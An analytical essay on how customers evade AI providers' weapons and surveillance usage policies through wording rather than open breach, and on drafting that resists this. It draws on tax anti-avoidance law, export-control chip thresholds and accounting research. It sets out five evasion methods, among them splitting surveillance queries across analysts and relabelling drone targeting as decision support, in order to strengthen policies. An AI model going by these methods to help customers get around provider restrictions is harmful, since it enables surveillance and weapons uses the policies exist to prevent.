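# Writing AI usage restrictions on weapons and surveillance that relabeling cannot get around

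## What usage restrictions are and how they are avoided without being broken

A usage policy is an AI provider's published rules on what customers may not do with its model. Most large providers have one. The rules cover uses ranging from spam and fraud to weapons and surveillance, though the last two became common entries only fairly recently. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compares the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024. All 30 banned unlawful content, but only seven named weapons and only seven named surveillance. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now has a separate heading for each. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, ban "weapons development, procurement, or use" and require prior approval for national security, law enforcement and intelligence work.

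Restrictions on surveillance and targeting are harder to write than a ban on spam, which can describe the forbidden output fairly directly. Surveillance and targeting consist largely of ordinary operations, such as sorting records, matching names or finding a vehicle in a photograph, and the customer chooses how to describe those operations to the provider. A customer can therefore comply with the wording of a ban and still do what the provider meant to stop.

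### The documents and the parties

A usage policy is legally binding only if a contract or license makes it so. Developers who run a model on their own servers usually put the restrictions in their terms of service, as Klyman explains, while developers who let people download a model put them in its copyright license. A model card, the information sheet that developers publish alongside a model, may list "out-of-scope" uses, but it is not an enforceable contract.

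Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* show how the hosted version works. They incorporate the usage policy by reference, so the policy is part of the contract even though it is on a separate page. The customer and its users must comply with the policy when using the model, and the customer must cooperate with reasonable requests for information about its use. Anthropic may suspend access if it reasonably believes that someone is violating the policy, and it is not liable for the resulting losses. Either side may end the contract for any reason, but Anthropic must give 30 days' notice. Disputes that the parties cannot settle go to a single private arbitrator, in Dublin for most European customers and in San Francisco for everyone else.

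OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an older contract that a Services Agreement has since replaced, worked in much the same way. Customers agreed not to violate the usage policies or let their end users violate them. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) override the main agreement wherever the two conflict, so reading the usage policy alone is not enough to know what a particular customer has agreed to.

The provider runs the model and writes the policy, and the direct customer signs the provider's contract. A reseller, which passes on access to the model, or an integrator, which builds the model into its own product, may come between the provider and the end user. The end user is whoever uses the model, and may never have seen the provider's terms. Anthropic's policy covers all of them, including people who reach its model, Claude, through cloud companies, authorized resellers or other firms' products.

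Written restrictions can be weaker, however, when a model is sold through another company. Anthropic's (2024) terms for customers using Claude through Google's Vertex cloud platform required them to make only "reasonable efforts" to keep their own users within the policy. Anthropic received data from the platform on the volume of use but not the content. Resale can also leave two customers of one provider under different versions of the same policy. When Anthropic sells through Carahsoft, a reseller that supplies the US government, the usage policy in effect on the day the order starts binds the customer. OpenAI, selling through the same reseller, agreed that later material changes to its policies would not apply unless the customer accepted them or the law required them.

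### Creative compliance

The legal scholar Doreen McBarnet uses the term "creative compliance" for keeping to the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) starts from four ways of responding to a tax bill. Some people pay willingly, some complain but pay, and some hide the money. Those with the resources can have lawyers rework the legal form of what they do until they can claim that it falls outside the law.

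Much of McBarnet's evidence comes from tax avoidance, but one of the clearest examples comes from company accounts. British law in the 1980s required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' losses and debts in its own accounts. Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity or controlled the composition of B's board. So A would set up B with two equal classes of shares, keep one and let its bank hold the other. A then owned half of B's equity and appointed half its directors, so B was not legally its subsidiary. But A's directors had two votes each and the bank's had one, so A controlled every decision B made while B's debts stayed out of A's accounts. McBarnet calls such a company an "orphan subsidiary".

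An avoider, on this account, searches the text for gaps, for exemptions the activity could fit, and for precise definitions or thresholds to stay just outside. Usage policies contain all three. Anthropic exempts "aggregated or anonymized analysis" from its surveillance ban, provided nobody uses it for the banned purposes, and OpenAI's ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces covers only "real-time" identification. Drafters cannot remove all such openings, because every rule has limits. McBarnet therefore gives people's attitude to the law as much weight as its wording. Creative compliance requires people who treat the law as "a material to be worked on" rather than as a policy to carry out.

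Some people who run up against a usage policy break it openly rather than practicing creative compliance. For example, Anthropic's policy explicitly prohibits banned customers from returning under a new account, so a customer who does this cannot argue that the wording allows it. The boundary between open breach and creative compliance is less firm than this example suggests, because creative compliance is only a claim to have complied. Nobody knows whether the claim is valid until someone contests it, and many such claims succeed because nobody does. McBarnet notes that the claim is useful even when it fails, since a scheme that loses in court rarely carries the stigma of fraud.

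Under standard terms, that protection is weaker against an AI provider than against a regulator. A regulator has to defeat the claim before it can punish anyone, but Anthropic can suspend a customer on a reasonable belief that it broke the rules, or end the contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. A clever reading of the policy therefore helps most when the provider cannot see what the customer is doing, or when the customer has enough bargaining power to get those terms removed from its contract.

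Honest disagreement about a vague word is different from avoidance. Picciotto (2007) argues in *Constructing Compliance* that a rule's meaning emerges and changes as the people who apply it and the people subject to it deal with each other. Anthropic's surveillance ban, for example, mentions "battlefield management". If a contractor uses a model to schedule fuel trucks near a front line, the contractor might regard that as logistics and Anthropic might regard it as battlefield management, and both might be sincere. One sign of good faith is that the activity, and the customer's description of it, would look the same if the clause did not exist. The fuel schedule passes this test, but the orphan subsidiary with its odd voting rights fails it. Providers seldom have enough information to apply the test with confidence, so an honest customer and a creative one may look alike for some time.

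Finally, a negotiated exception changes the restriction by agreement. Anthropic's policy allows contracts that tailor the restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal authorities, if Anthropic judges the remaining safeguards adequate. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes an arrangement that lets selected agencies use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, while the other restrictions, including those on disinformation campaigns and weapons, stay in place. OpenAI grants exceptions case by case, each for one partner and one use under stated conditions. A customer acting within an exception is not avoiding the restriction, though outsiders who compare its conduct with the public policy may think it is. Providers do not always grant what a customer wants. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), an entry in a log of changes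 to company terms, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lift its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

People also do the reverse of creative compliance. In *Creative Non-compliance*, Meers, Halliday and Tomlinson (2023) studied people under the British Covid-19 lockdowns who broke the letter of the restrictions while keeping, as they saw it, to the spirit. A usage policy can produce the same situation. Anthropic bans tracking a person's physical location without their consent, and a mountain rescue team that uses a model to find a lost hiker from phone signals does not have the hiker's consent. Hardly anyone would want the ban to stop the rescue. Widening a clause to stop people from avoiding it will also prohibit more uses like this rescue.

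### Five ways around a clause

The methods that matter for weapons and surveillance restrictions fall into five groups. The customers in these examples are hypothetical.

1. Renaming the activity. Anthropic's surveillance ban mentions "predictive policing", so a police force orders a "neighborhood resource forecast" that scores the same residents.
2. Splitting the activity into innocent parts. One analyst asks which phone stays overnight at an address, another asks who rents the place, and a third asks where that tenant works, so that nobody ever requests a profile.
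3. Routing the activity through another party. An agency that has accepted a ban buys finished reports from a data company that runs the model on the agency's behalf.
4. Adopting a narrow legal definition. An agency promises not to conduct "surveillance" and takes the word to mean live interception of communications, which leaves out every record that it can buy.
5. Relying on a word about intent. Anthropic bans compiling dossiers on people "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm", and a security firm compiles them on protest organizers for the stated purpose of event safety.

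Each of these methods exploits a different weakness, and a determined customer will combine several. Renaming works best against a list that the parties read as complete. Anthropic's contract partly guards against that reading by stating that the word "including", which introduces the examples under each heading of the usage policy, does not limit the policy to those examples. Splitting works against a reviewer who looks at one request at a time. Anthropic bans coordinating malicious activity across several accounts, but an analyst can divide a task just as well within one account.

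Routing works because a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. OpenAI's restrictions on training rival models address this explicitly by covering work the customer does itself, for another party or "through someone acting on your behalf". Its weapons ban and privacy rules have no such clause, though the policy includes a general warning that users who circumvent the rules can lose access. The remaining two methods leave the activity visible and dispute the meaning of a term or the customer's state of mind. Of the five methods, exploiting a word about intent is probably the easiest, since the customer writes the record of its own purposes.

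### Rules, standards and purpose clauses

Legal writers divide restrictions into rules and standards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) defines a rule as getting its content before people act, and a standard as getting its content afterwards, when somebody judges what they did. OpenAI's ban on "facial recognition databases without data subject consent" is close to a pure rule, because a customer can check its database against the words in advance. OpenAI's requirement that national security customers preserve "appropriate human judgment" is a standard, because someone has to decide later what was appropriate for a particular system. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) points out that precision is a separate matter, so a rule may be crude or finely drawn. A purpose clause states what a restriction is meant to prevent and guides whoever has to read the other clauses. It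 is neither a rule nor a standard. Anthropic's policy opens with a purpose clause, which gives the document's aim as preventing uses that "create or contribute to real-world harm".

Rules err by covering too much or too little. A ban on location tracking that also blocks the search for a lost hiker is overinclusive, and a ban on real-time identification that misses an hour-old recording is underinclusive. People avoiding a restriction exploit underinclusive rules, which they can study beforehand because a rule's content is set in advance. A standard leaves more to be decided when it is applied, so it gives them less to plan around. But it also makes planning harder for honest customers, and its effect depends heavily on who judges and when.

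### Two invented cases

Both of the following cases are invented and include only enough detail to compare different wordings.

In case A, a government agency buys phone location records from a data broker. These are commercially acquired data, meaning personal data that the agency purchased instead of collecting. The agency has a list of several hundred named people and knows which phone belongs to each. Over some months, its staff send a model thousands of separate questions, such as where a phone spent Tuesday night, which of two phones reached a café first, or how many times a phone stopped at a given clinic. Each question concerns one or two people, and each answer is about a line long. The agency's own software files the answers under the people's names. None of the staff asks the model for a profile, and nobody intercepts a call or a message. The agency is a direct customer, its contract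 incorporates a usage policy that bans surveillance, and it tells the provider that it uses the model for data analysis.

In case B, a drone maker builds a model into the control software it sells to an army. The drone's cameras pick out vehicles and people, and the software passes descriptions of them to the model, which ranks them as targets. An operator sees the highest-ranked target on a screen with one button to approve it and one to reject it. Operators usually press a button within a few seconds, and the drone attacks what they approve. The model never issues the command to fire. The drone maker is the direct customer, and the army's operators are the end users. The model provider's usage policy bans the use of its models for weapons targeting, but the drone maker's documentation describes the feature as decision support.

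## Specific lists of banned uses

The most direct way to restrict a use is to name it. Most usage policies consist largely of bans on particular acts, products or thresholds, grouped under headings. The argument for specific bans is that customers can tell in advance what is off limits, the provider can easily prove a breach, a customer who does the named thing has little room to deny it, and software can do much of the checking. All four claims are partly true, but they are weaker for surveillance and targeting than for uses such as spam.

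### The four premises

Specific lists give fair notice, which mainly helps honest customers. Anthropic bans integrating weapons "onto drones, vehicles, or any unmanned or autonomous platforms", so a drone company's lawyer can warn the engineers before they write any code. Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes the rewrite as simpler language with clear examples and no new rules. Klyman expects most business customers to follow a policy even where the provider can hardly enforce it, because a breach exposes them to legal risk. But long lists give less notice than they seem to, because they differ between providers. Klyman counted 127 distinct prohibited uses across 30 policies. Amazon's cloud service at the time sold models from seven developers, and Anthropic's list matched each of the others on fewer than 60 percent of those categories, so a customer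 who switched models also had to learn a different list.

A provider can easily prove a violation only if its own records contain evidence of every element of the ban. OpenAI bans building facial recognition databases without the consent of the people in them. The provider's logs may contain a request for code that matches faces against a database, but they will not show whether anyone consented. Anthropic's ban on tracking people without their consent has the same problem. In both cases the provider has to ask the customer, whose answer may be incomplete.

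When a ban names a specific act, a customer that has plainly done it has to dispute the facts, which is usually harder than disputing a definition. Short bans are also easier to defend in public, because a journalist can repeat them in one sentence. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, gave the limits in the company's military contract as no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. A customer could still dispute what counts as "mass" or "directing", though. The drone maker in case B could answer that the operator directs the weapon and the model only ranks.

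Of the premises behind specific lists, the one about automation has changed most. Lists had a larger advantage when filters searched for keywords, but a language model can apply a broad question, such as whether a request helps to locate a particular person, almost as easily as it can apply a list. Google looks for misuse with a combination of automated systems and human review, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page, and a list gives both of them categories for sorting requests. Violations are still hard to find when they are rare. Suppose that one request in 10,000 breaks a rule, and that a classifier catches 95 percent of the bad requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of the good ones. Out of a million requests, it flags about 95 bad ones and about 10,000 good ones, so reviewers find roughly one real breach in every 106 flags. In case A, where agency staff ask thousands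 of small questions, no single request would match a category.

### When a list costs less than a standard

Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards depends largely on how often people apply them. A rule costs more to write because the lawmaker has to settle its content in advance. Under a standard, lawyers advising clients and judges deciding cases repeat much of that work each time. If a rule costs D more to write and saves s each time somebody applies it, it is cheaper overall once people apply it more than D/s times. For example, if a careful definition costs a provider an extra $60,000 and saves $200 per decision, it pays for itself after 300 decisions.

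When advice about what a standard requires is expensive, people may guess instead. Kaplow argues that a somewhat crude rule can therefore produce better conduct than a standard that would be more accurate if everyone understood it.

Lists therefore suit conduct that is common and much the same from case to case, such as a jealous partner trying to follow someone's phone. A provider has few military or intelligence customers, however, and each has its own systems and legal powers. It may well take less work to judge their projects one at a time than to write a list. OpenAI does this before the use begins by requiring approval for national security and police work. The customer learns in advance whether its project is allowed, without needing a detailed rule, but the provider has to spend staff time on every application and depends on the customer describing its project honestly.

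Kaplow's calculation treats the number of cases as fixed, but avoidance changes it. David Weisbach made this point about tax in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). A rule can safely omit an odd transaction while it is rare, but if the rule taxes that transaction lightly, planners will make it common, and the government will have to write another rule. Something similar probably holds for usage policies, since few police forces would order a "neighborhood resource forecast" if no provider had banned predictive policing.

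### What the lists ban in late 2026

Five large providers' lists differ widely. Anthropic's current policy took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, eight days before OpenAI's. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has been in force since December of that year. xAI's policy now appears under the name SpaceXSI (2026), and the present version took effect on August 14. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* covers a family of downloadable models and repeats the military wording used for Llama 3. Customers of Meta's hosted service accept a separate policy, according to terms ConductAtlas logged in August 2026, so the Llama wording may not bind them.

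| Provider | Weapons | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" | "real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces"; profiling people's private information without authorization |
| Anthropic | software for operating weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement" | "target or track a person or their property without that person's consent" |
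| Google | no item | content that "tracks or monitors people without their consent" |
| Meta (Llama) | "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications"; guns and illegal weapons | "espionage" |
| SpaceXSI (xAI) | "bioweapons, chemical weapons, or weapons of mass destruction" | "espionage"; "stalking, doxing" |

CBRNE stands for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Anthropic's list is by far the longest, with six items on weapons and nine on surveillance and policing.

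These differences largely decide case B, in which a model ranks targets for a drone operator. Anthropic's item names targeting software, so it covers the ranking no matter who fires the weapon. OpenAI's covers it if ranking targets counts as weapons use, which the drone maker would dispute. SpaceXSI names only weapons of mass destruction, so it would have to rely on its general ban on critically harming human life. Google would have to argue that a ranked list facilitates violence. Meta's wording is the broadest because it names the whole military field, so it would cover both the drone and the contractor from the previous section who schedules fuel trucks. Meta nevertheless announced in November 2024 that it would let US defense agencies and their contractors use Llama.

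Anthropic's policy also fits case A most closely. Its tracking ban extends to "analysis of previously collected data", which includes location records bought from a broker. OpenAI's ban on "real-time" identification doesn't cover those records, but its general rule against aggregating or profiling private information probably does. Google bans generating content that tracks people, and the agency could say that a one-line answer about a phone doesn't track anyone.

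The length of a list does not show how well it works. In 2024 Klyman found 69 prohibited uses in Anthropic's policy, 46 in OpenAI's and six in that of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Developers who let people download their models can rarely see how the models are used, yet their policies averaged 24.5 prohibited uses, against 20 for other developers. Klyman suggests that companies may find it easier to publish long lists when they cannot enforce them.

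### What a list leaves out

In January 2024, OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from the uses its policy banned but kept the ban on weapons development. eeDesignIt's *OpenAI Changes ‘Military and Warfare’ Usage Ban Wording* reports a spokesperson's explanation that OpenAI was already working on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that it was unclear whether the old wording allowed this. That is a fair complaint about an overly broad rule, but the deletion opened the way to far more than cybersecurity, because anyone comparing the two versions could conclude that OpenAI now accepted military work short of weapons. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Why Is Tech Giant OpenAI Weakening Firm's Stance Against Business With Militaries?*, called it disingenuous to contribute to warfighting platforms while claiming not to take part in developing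 or using weapons. OpenAI's own changelog describes the January 2024 update as making the policies "clearer" and does not mention the military.

Smaller edits can cause the same trouble. The xAI (2025) list included both "spying" and "espionage", while SpaceXSI's list has only "espionage". The edit may only have removed a redundancy, since the words overlap. But a private investigator could argue that espionage concerns state or company secrets, and that the company deliberately stopped objecting to surveillance of ordinary people.

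Lawyers use the name *expressio unius est exclusio alterius* for the presumption that naming one thing excludes things left unnamed. Anthropic bans "illegally" acquiring or selling weapons, which implies that lawful purchases are acceptable, whereas OpenAI bans weapons procurement without that qualifier. An army purchasing office that asks a model to compare rifle quotes would seem to comply with Anthropic's list and break OpenAI's. The presumption can also hurt honest users. Anthropic's surveillance section ends with a list of activities it does not prohibit, including journalism and consensual tracking. The list omits mountain rescue, so a cautious employee would conclude that Anthropic bans the search for a lost hiker.

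The rule of *ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind") limits general words at the end of a list to things that resemble the listed items. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), a federal statute punished taking a stolen motor vehicle across state lines, and defined motor vehicles as cars, trucks, motorcycles and any other self-propelled vehicle not designed to run on rails. McBoyle had moved a stolen airplane from Illinois to Oklahoma. An airplane fits the closing words literally, but the Supreme Court held that the statute did not cover it, because the list brought to mind vehicles that travel on land and people should have fair warning of what the law will punish. Congress did not add aircraft until 1945.

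Courts apply the idea to contracts too. In *Kel Kim v. Central Markets* (1987), the tenant of a roller-skating rink could not get the liability insurance that its lease required. The lease excused failures caused by strikes, war, bad weather and "other similar causes". New York's highest court held that being unable to get insurance was not a similar cause.

Drafting can weaken both presumptions. In *Chevron v. Echazabal* (2002), the Supreme Court refused to treat a statutory defense as complete, partly because Congress had introduced it with the words "may include". Anthropic's contract similarly provides that "including" does not limit the policy. A customer therefore cannot claim that a use is acceptable merely because the list omits it, but can still argue that the use is of a different kind. Anthropic's examples of tracking are facial recognition, battlefield management, predictive policing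 and monitoring in law enforcement investigations. A landlord who uses Claude to follow tenants' movements could argue that the item covers only armies and police, but the argument is weak because the ban protects any "person".

### Chips designed to fit under a limit

Thresholds also fail because they show someone evading a ban exactly how much to change. Usage policies rarely contain numbers, but some of their words work like thresholds. OpenAI bans predicting that someone will commit a crime "based solely on" their personal traits or on profiling. A customer who adds another fact, such as a past arrest, can say the prediction is no longer based solely on those things.

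US export controls on AI chips show how a company with money and engineers can get around specific limits. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring a license to export a chip to China if it had both a performance score of at least 4,800, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, and a rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600, so it needed a license. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same score but a rate of 400. In 2023 it added the H800, a version of the much faster H100 with the rate cut from 900 to 400. The limits were meant to hold back the training of advanced models, but the Chinese company DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on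 2,048 H800s.

The October 2023 revision dropped the data rate, so a score of 4,800 was now enough to require a license. It also added a measure of performance per square millimeter, which made it harder to get the same computing power from many smaller chips. A lower tier began at a score of 2,400. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, had already warned that if a company redesigned a chip around the limits, she would restrict it the next day, but the government did not require a license for the H20 until April 2025. Officials then changed course and began granting licenses that summer. In January 2026 the bureau kept the 2023 thresholds for deciding which chips need a license, but agreed to consider sales to China case by case for chips scoring under 21,000 with memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, with a score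 of about 15,800, qualified.

Nvidia broke no rule, and the bureau could measure what its chips could do. Usage restrictions are harder to enforce, because a customer can redescribe a project in an afternoon instead of redesigning a chip, and the provider may never see the finished system. Providers can respond faster, however. OpenAI announced its latest changes on October 21 and put them into force 30 days later, whereas the bureau took a year to deal with the A800. Responding quickly does little when a customer's contract freezes an older version of the policy.

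### Studies of precise and imprecise standards

Accounting offers the best evidence on whether precise wording encourages avoidance, because some standards use numerical cut-offs and others rely on general terms. American standards once required companies to treat a lease much like a purchase and record the debt on their balance sheets if the lease ran for at least 75 percent of the asset's life or the payments were worth at least 90 percent of its value. Companies could keep the debt off their balance sheets by staying just below both thresholds.

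Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002), in *Evidence from Auditors about Managers' and Auditors' Earnings Management Decisions*, surveyed 253 auditors at one of the five largest accounting firms. The auditors described 515 cases in which they believed a client was trying to manage its reported earnings. Managers tended to design transactions around precise standards and to rely on convenient judgments when standards were imprecise. Auditors were less likely to demand a correction when the client had structured a transaction to fit a precise standard.

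The auditors' reluctance probably carries over to AI contracts. A reviewer whose customer has a good textual defense is in much the same position as an auditor looking at a lease that runs for 74 percent of the asset's life. The study does not show that looser wording reduces total manipulation, because managers found ways to manipulate under both kinds of standard. It also relies on auditors' recollections of the attempts they noticed.

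In *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011) asked experienced preparers of company accounts to classify a hypothetical lease under either a standard with precise cut-offs or a less precise one. Preparers using the less precise standard were less likely to choose the aggressive treatment, which kept the debt off the balance sheet. A strong audit committee reduced aggressive choices under the precise standard but made little difference under the other. A second experiment suggested that preparers were less aggressive under the less precise standard partly because they feared regulators would second-guess them.

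That reason limits what AI providers can learn from the result. American companies fear a securities regulator, and a vague term frightens a customer only if somebody with power over that customer may later read the term strictly. This is true of a small software firm that depends on a provider's model, but not of a defense ministry that has negotiated the right to interpret its own contract. In Jamal and Tan's experiment, reported in *Joint Effects of Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Standards and Auditor Type in Constraining Financial Managers' Aggressive Reporting* (2010), looser standards similarly restrained financial managers only when the auditor was also inclined to look to principles.

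Another supposed advantage of precise lists is that different people will apply them the same way. John and Valerie Braithwaite examined this in *The Politics of Legalism* (1995), a study of nursing-home inspection. Australian inspectors worked with 31 broad standards, such as whether a home respected its residents' privacy and dignity, while American inspectors had more than 500 specific ones. When independent raters assessed Australian homes alongside the government's teams, the two sets of ratings agreed closely. The Braithwaites argued that the American system was less consistent because no inspector could attend to 500 items, so each concentrated on some and neglected others. The Australians could discuss every standard with residents, staff and each other before settling on a rating.

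The two countries differ in much besides their standards, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of precision. The problem with long lists applies fairly directly to a provider's human reviewers, who are also likely to know a few items well and forget the rest. Software does not forget items this way, which is an advantage for lists that a classifier can check. The reassuring finding that Australian inspectors agreed is harder to apply here, because those inspectors had walked through the homes and talked to residents. A reviewer at an AI company usually has only the customer's requests and the customer's own account of their purpose.

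## General anti-avoidance rules in tax law

Tax authorities mostly respond to creative compliance with detailed rules against particular schemes, but many countries also have a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets the authority disregard an arrangement that fits the wording of the tax code but defeats its policy. New Zealand passed what seems to have been the first in 1879, according to Prebble and Prebble, in *Does the Use of General Anti-Avoidance Rules to Combat Tax Avoidance*. An anti-avoidance clause in a usage policy would do much the same job, and tax law has the longest record of how such provisions work in practice.

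Prebble and Prebble place tax avoidance between evasion and mitigation. Evasion means lying about income, and mitigation is tax lawyers' term for using a relief as the law intends, for example by deducting a gift to charity. They admit that the border between avoidance and mitigation is hard to define usefully.

### A circular scheme in numbers

The following invented scheme is a simplified version of one that British promoters sold in the 1970s. Suppose a country taxes capital gains at 20 percent, lets people subtract losses on shares from their gains, and exempts any gain on a loan. A farmer has sold land at a gain of £1 million and owes £200,000 in tax. A promoter offers to remove the bill for £30,000.

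1. The promoter's bank lends the farmer £2 million for a day.
2. The farmer buys all the shares in a new company for £1 million and lends the company the other £1 million.
3. A term in the loan lets the farmer double the amount that the company must repay, and the farmer does so.
4. The company repays £2 million, which leaves it with nothing, and the farmer closes it down.
5. The farmer repays the bank.

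On paper, the farmer has gained £1 million on the loan, which is exempt, and lost £1 million on the shares, which cancels the gain on the land. In reality, the farmer has lost only the fee and is £170,000 better off. Every document is genuine and the tax return describes each step truthfully, so this is not evasion.

### How the courts moved from form to substance

The classic authority for accepting such documents at face value is the Duke of Westminster's case (1936). The Duke could not deduct his servants' wages from his taxable income, but he could deduct annual sums that he had promised by deed. He therefore signed deeds promising regular payments to his gardener and other employees, who were expected to claim only the balance of their usual wages. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held by four to one that the payments were what the deeds called them, not wages, so the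 Duke could deduct them. A court that took the same approach to the farmer would find each of the five steps genuine and allow the loss.

Evelyn Gregory, the taxpayer in the US Supreme Court case *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), wanted to sell shares that her company held. If the company had given them to her directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead she set up a second company, moved the shares into it under a rule that exempted corporate reorganizations, and dissolved it within days. She then received the shares and reported a capital gain, which was taxed more lightly. Her steps matched the statute's definition of a reorganization word for word, but the Court held that the definition covered only transfers made as part of a plan for the business, and the second company had never done any business. The Court reached this result by interpreting the word "reorganization", without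 adding a rule to the statute.

British courts eventually adopted a similar approach in *Ramsay* (1981), which concerned the kind of scheme the farmer bought. Lord Wilberforce accepted that a court must respect genuine documents, but said it need not look at a transaction "in blinkers, isolated from any context". The Lords considered the whole series of transactions together and found neither a gain nor a loss. On that reasoning, the farmer would owe the full £200,000. In case A, the agency asks a model thousands of small questions about people's phones, and its software files every answer under a name. Because the answers are collected this way, the same reasoning would treat the questions as one exercise in profiling.

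*Furniss v. Dawson* (1984) turned this into a two-part test, which Freedman (2004), in *Defining Taxpayer Responsibility*, quotes from Lord Brightman's judgment. The steps had to be planned in advance as a series, and some of them had to have no commercial purpose apart from avoiding tax. Taxpayers then tried to fall outside the test. In *Bowater* (1988), the company wanted to sell land for about £250,000, and a special tax applied to development gains above £50,000. It sold the land in five shares to five sister companies for £36,000 each, and each of them resold its share to the buyer for £50,000, making a gain of only £14,000. Prebble and Prebble point out that this was economically a single sale, but the Lords let the arrangement stand. Negotiations with the buyer had broken down for a while after the split, so the final sale was not certain when Bowater divided the land.

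Other taxpayers created the uncertainty on purpose. In *Scottish Provident* (2004), the parties chose an option price that left a small chance that their steps would not cancel out, so that nobody could call the series prearranged. The Lords ignored that chance because the parties had acted as if it did not exist. Freedman observes that people can comply creatively with a judge's formula just as they can with a statute.

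*Barclays Mercantile v. Mawson* (2004) set the limit on *Ramsay*. A finance company in the Barclays group bought a pipeline from the Irish Gas Board for about £91 million and leased it back to the board. The board had to deposit the money with a company connected to Barclays as security for the rent, so the money went round in a circle, and Barclays would not have done the deal without the tax relief for buying equipment. The High Court ruled against Barclays, but the Court of Appeal and the House of Lords ruled in its favor. The finance company qualified for the relief because it had spent money on equipment for its leasing trade, and what the seller did with the money did not matter.

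Courts since then have asked whether the statute, "construed purposively", applies to the transaction, "viewed realistically". *Spirit of the law* (Dodwell, 2015) describes this formula, which comes from a Hong Kong judgment, as the modern British approach. The farmer still loses under it, because relief for losses requires an actual loss. But viewing the facts realistically helps only with the facts that the rule covers. If a usage policy banned only models that issue the command to fire, the drone maker in case B would comply even on a realistic view of its software, because an operator does press the button.

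The courts still do not accept that *Ramsay* defeats every scheme. 5 Stone Buildings' *Judgment from the Upper Tribunal in the GCH tax litigation* reports that in June 2026 an appeal tribunal dismissed the British tax authority's claim against three family trusts, a company and a partnership. The taxpayers had moved an asset into the partnership, and its liquidation was meant to eliminate the earlier gain. According to Tax Journal's *When Ramsay does not rescue HMRC*, the authority relied on *Ramsay* to argue that the partnership was not really in business for profit. The lower tribunal had found that it was, and the scheme was upheld.

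### The statutory tests

Congress put the American courts' approach into section 7701(o) of the tax code in 2010. Where the "economic substance doctrine" is relevant, a transaction keeps its tax benefits only if it changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way apart from federal income tax effects, and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it apart from those effects. The farmer's scheme fails both conditions. A taxpayer whose transaction fails either one owes a penalty of 20 percent of the unpaid tax, or 40 percent if the return did not disclose the transaction. Liability is strict, so a lawyer's favorable opinion is no defense.

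The leading recent case is *Liberty Global v. United States*. The 2017 tax reform let American companies deduct dividends from foreign subsidiaries and imposed a new tax on much of those subsidiaries' income, but the two provisions took effect at different times. During the gap, the telecommunications group Liberty Global used four steps, which it called Project Soy, to create $2.4 billion of foreign earnings. It then sold a subsidiary to a foreign affiliate and claimed the gain as a deductible dividend. The Treasury wrote a specific regulation to close the gap, but a court struck it down because the department had not invited public comment. The government then relied on the general rule in section 7701(o) and defeated the company's claim for a refund, which Bloomberg Government's *Liberty Global $110 Million Tax Plan Fails Substance Test* (2026) puts at $110 million.

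Liberty Global conceded that Project Soy met neither condition but argued that the doctrine was not relevant, because each step was a basic business transaction such as setting up a company. In April 2026 the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the argument by two to one and judged the project as a whole. The majority found the doctrine relevant because the company was using the tax code mechanically to get a benefit that Congress had not intended. The dissenting judge thought a court should first decide from earlier cases whether the doctrine was relevant, and only then apply the two conditions. The US Tax Court had unanimously required that first step in *Patel* (2025). In August the full appeals court declined to rehear the case, though three judges voted to do so (*Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States*, 2026). For now, the reach of the American test therefore depends on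 which court hears the appeal.

Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit affirms District Court economic substance doctrine* advises companies to record their nontax reasons for a transaction at the time. It also cites a district court that called the purpose condition "not a demanding standard". The purpose condition thus has the same weakness as intent wording in a usage policy, because well-advised people write down acceptable motives.

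Britain passed its general anti-abuse rule in 2013, and HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, applies it in two stages. The first, set out in ICAS's *Dirty dozen*, is whether one could reasonably conclude that getting a tax advantage was a main purpose of the arrangement. The farmer's scheme had no other main purpose. The second stage is the "double reasonableness" test, under which an arrangement is "abusive" only if it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". A judge who finds the farmer's scheme unreasonable must still consider whether sensible, informed people could disagree. If they could, the taxpayer wins. The judge has to consider whether the result fits the principles behind the law, whether the scheme exploits a shortcoming in the law, and whether it includes contrived or abnormal steps. Step 3 of the farmer's scheme would be hard to defend as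 normal, because no lender who expected to be repaid out of a company's own funds would gain by doubling the debt and ruining the company.

HMRC has to prove abuse, and it generally must ask an advisory panel for an opinion before it can cancel the tax advantage. Three panel members consider each case. A court must take their opinion into account but need not follow it. If the rule applies, HMRC can adjust the bill in a "just and reasonable" way, and since September 2016 it can add a penalty of up to 60 percent of the tax at stake.

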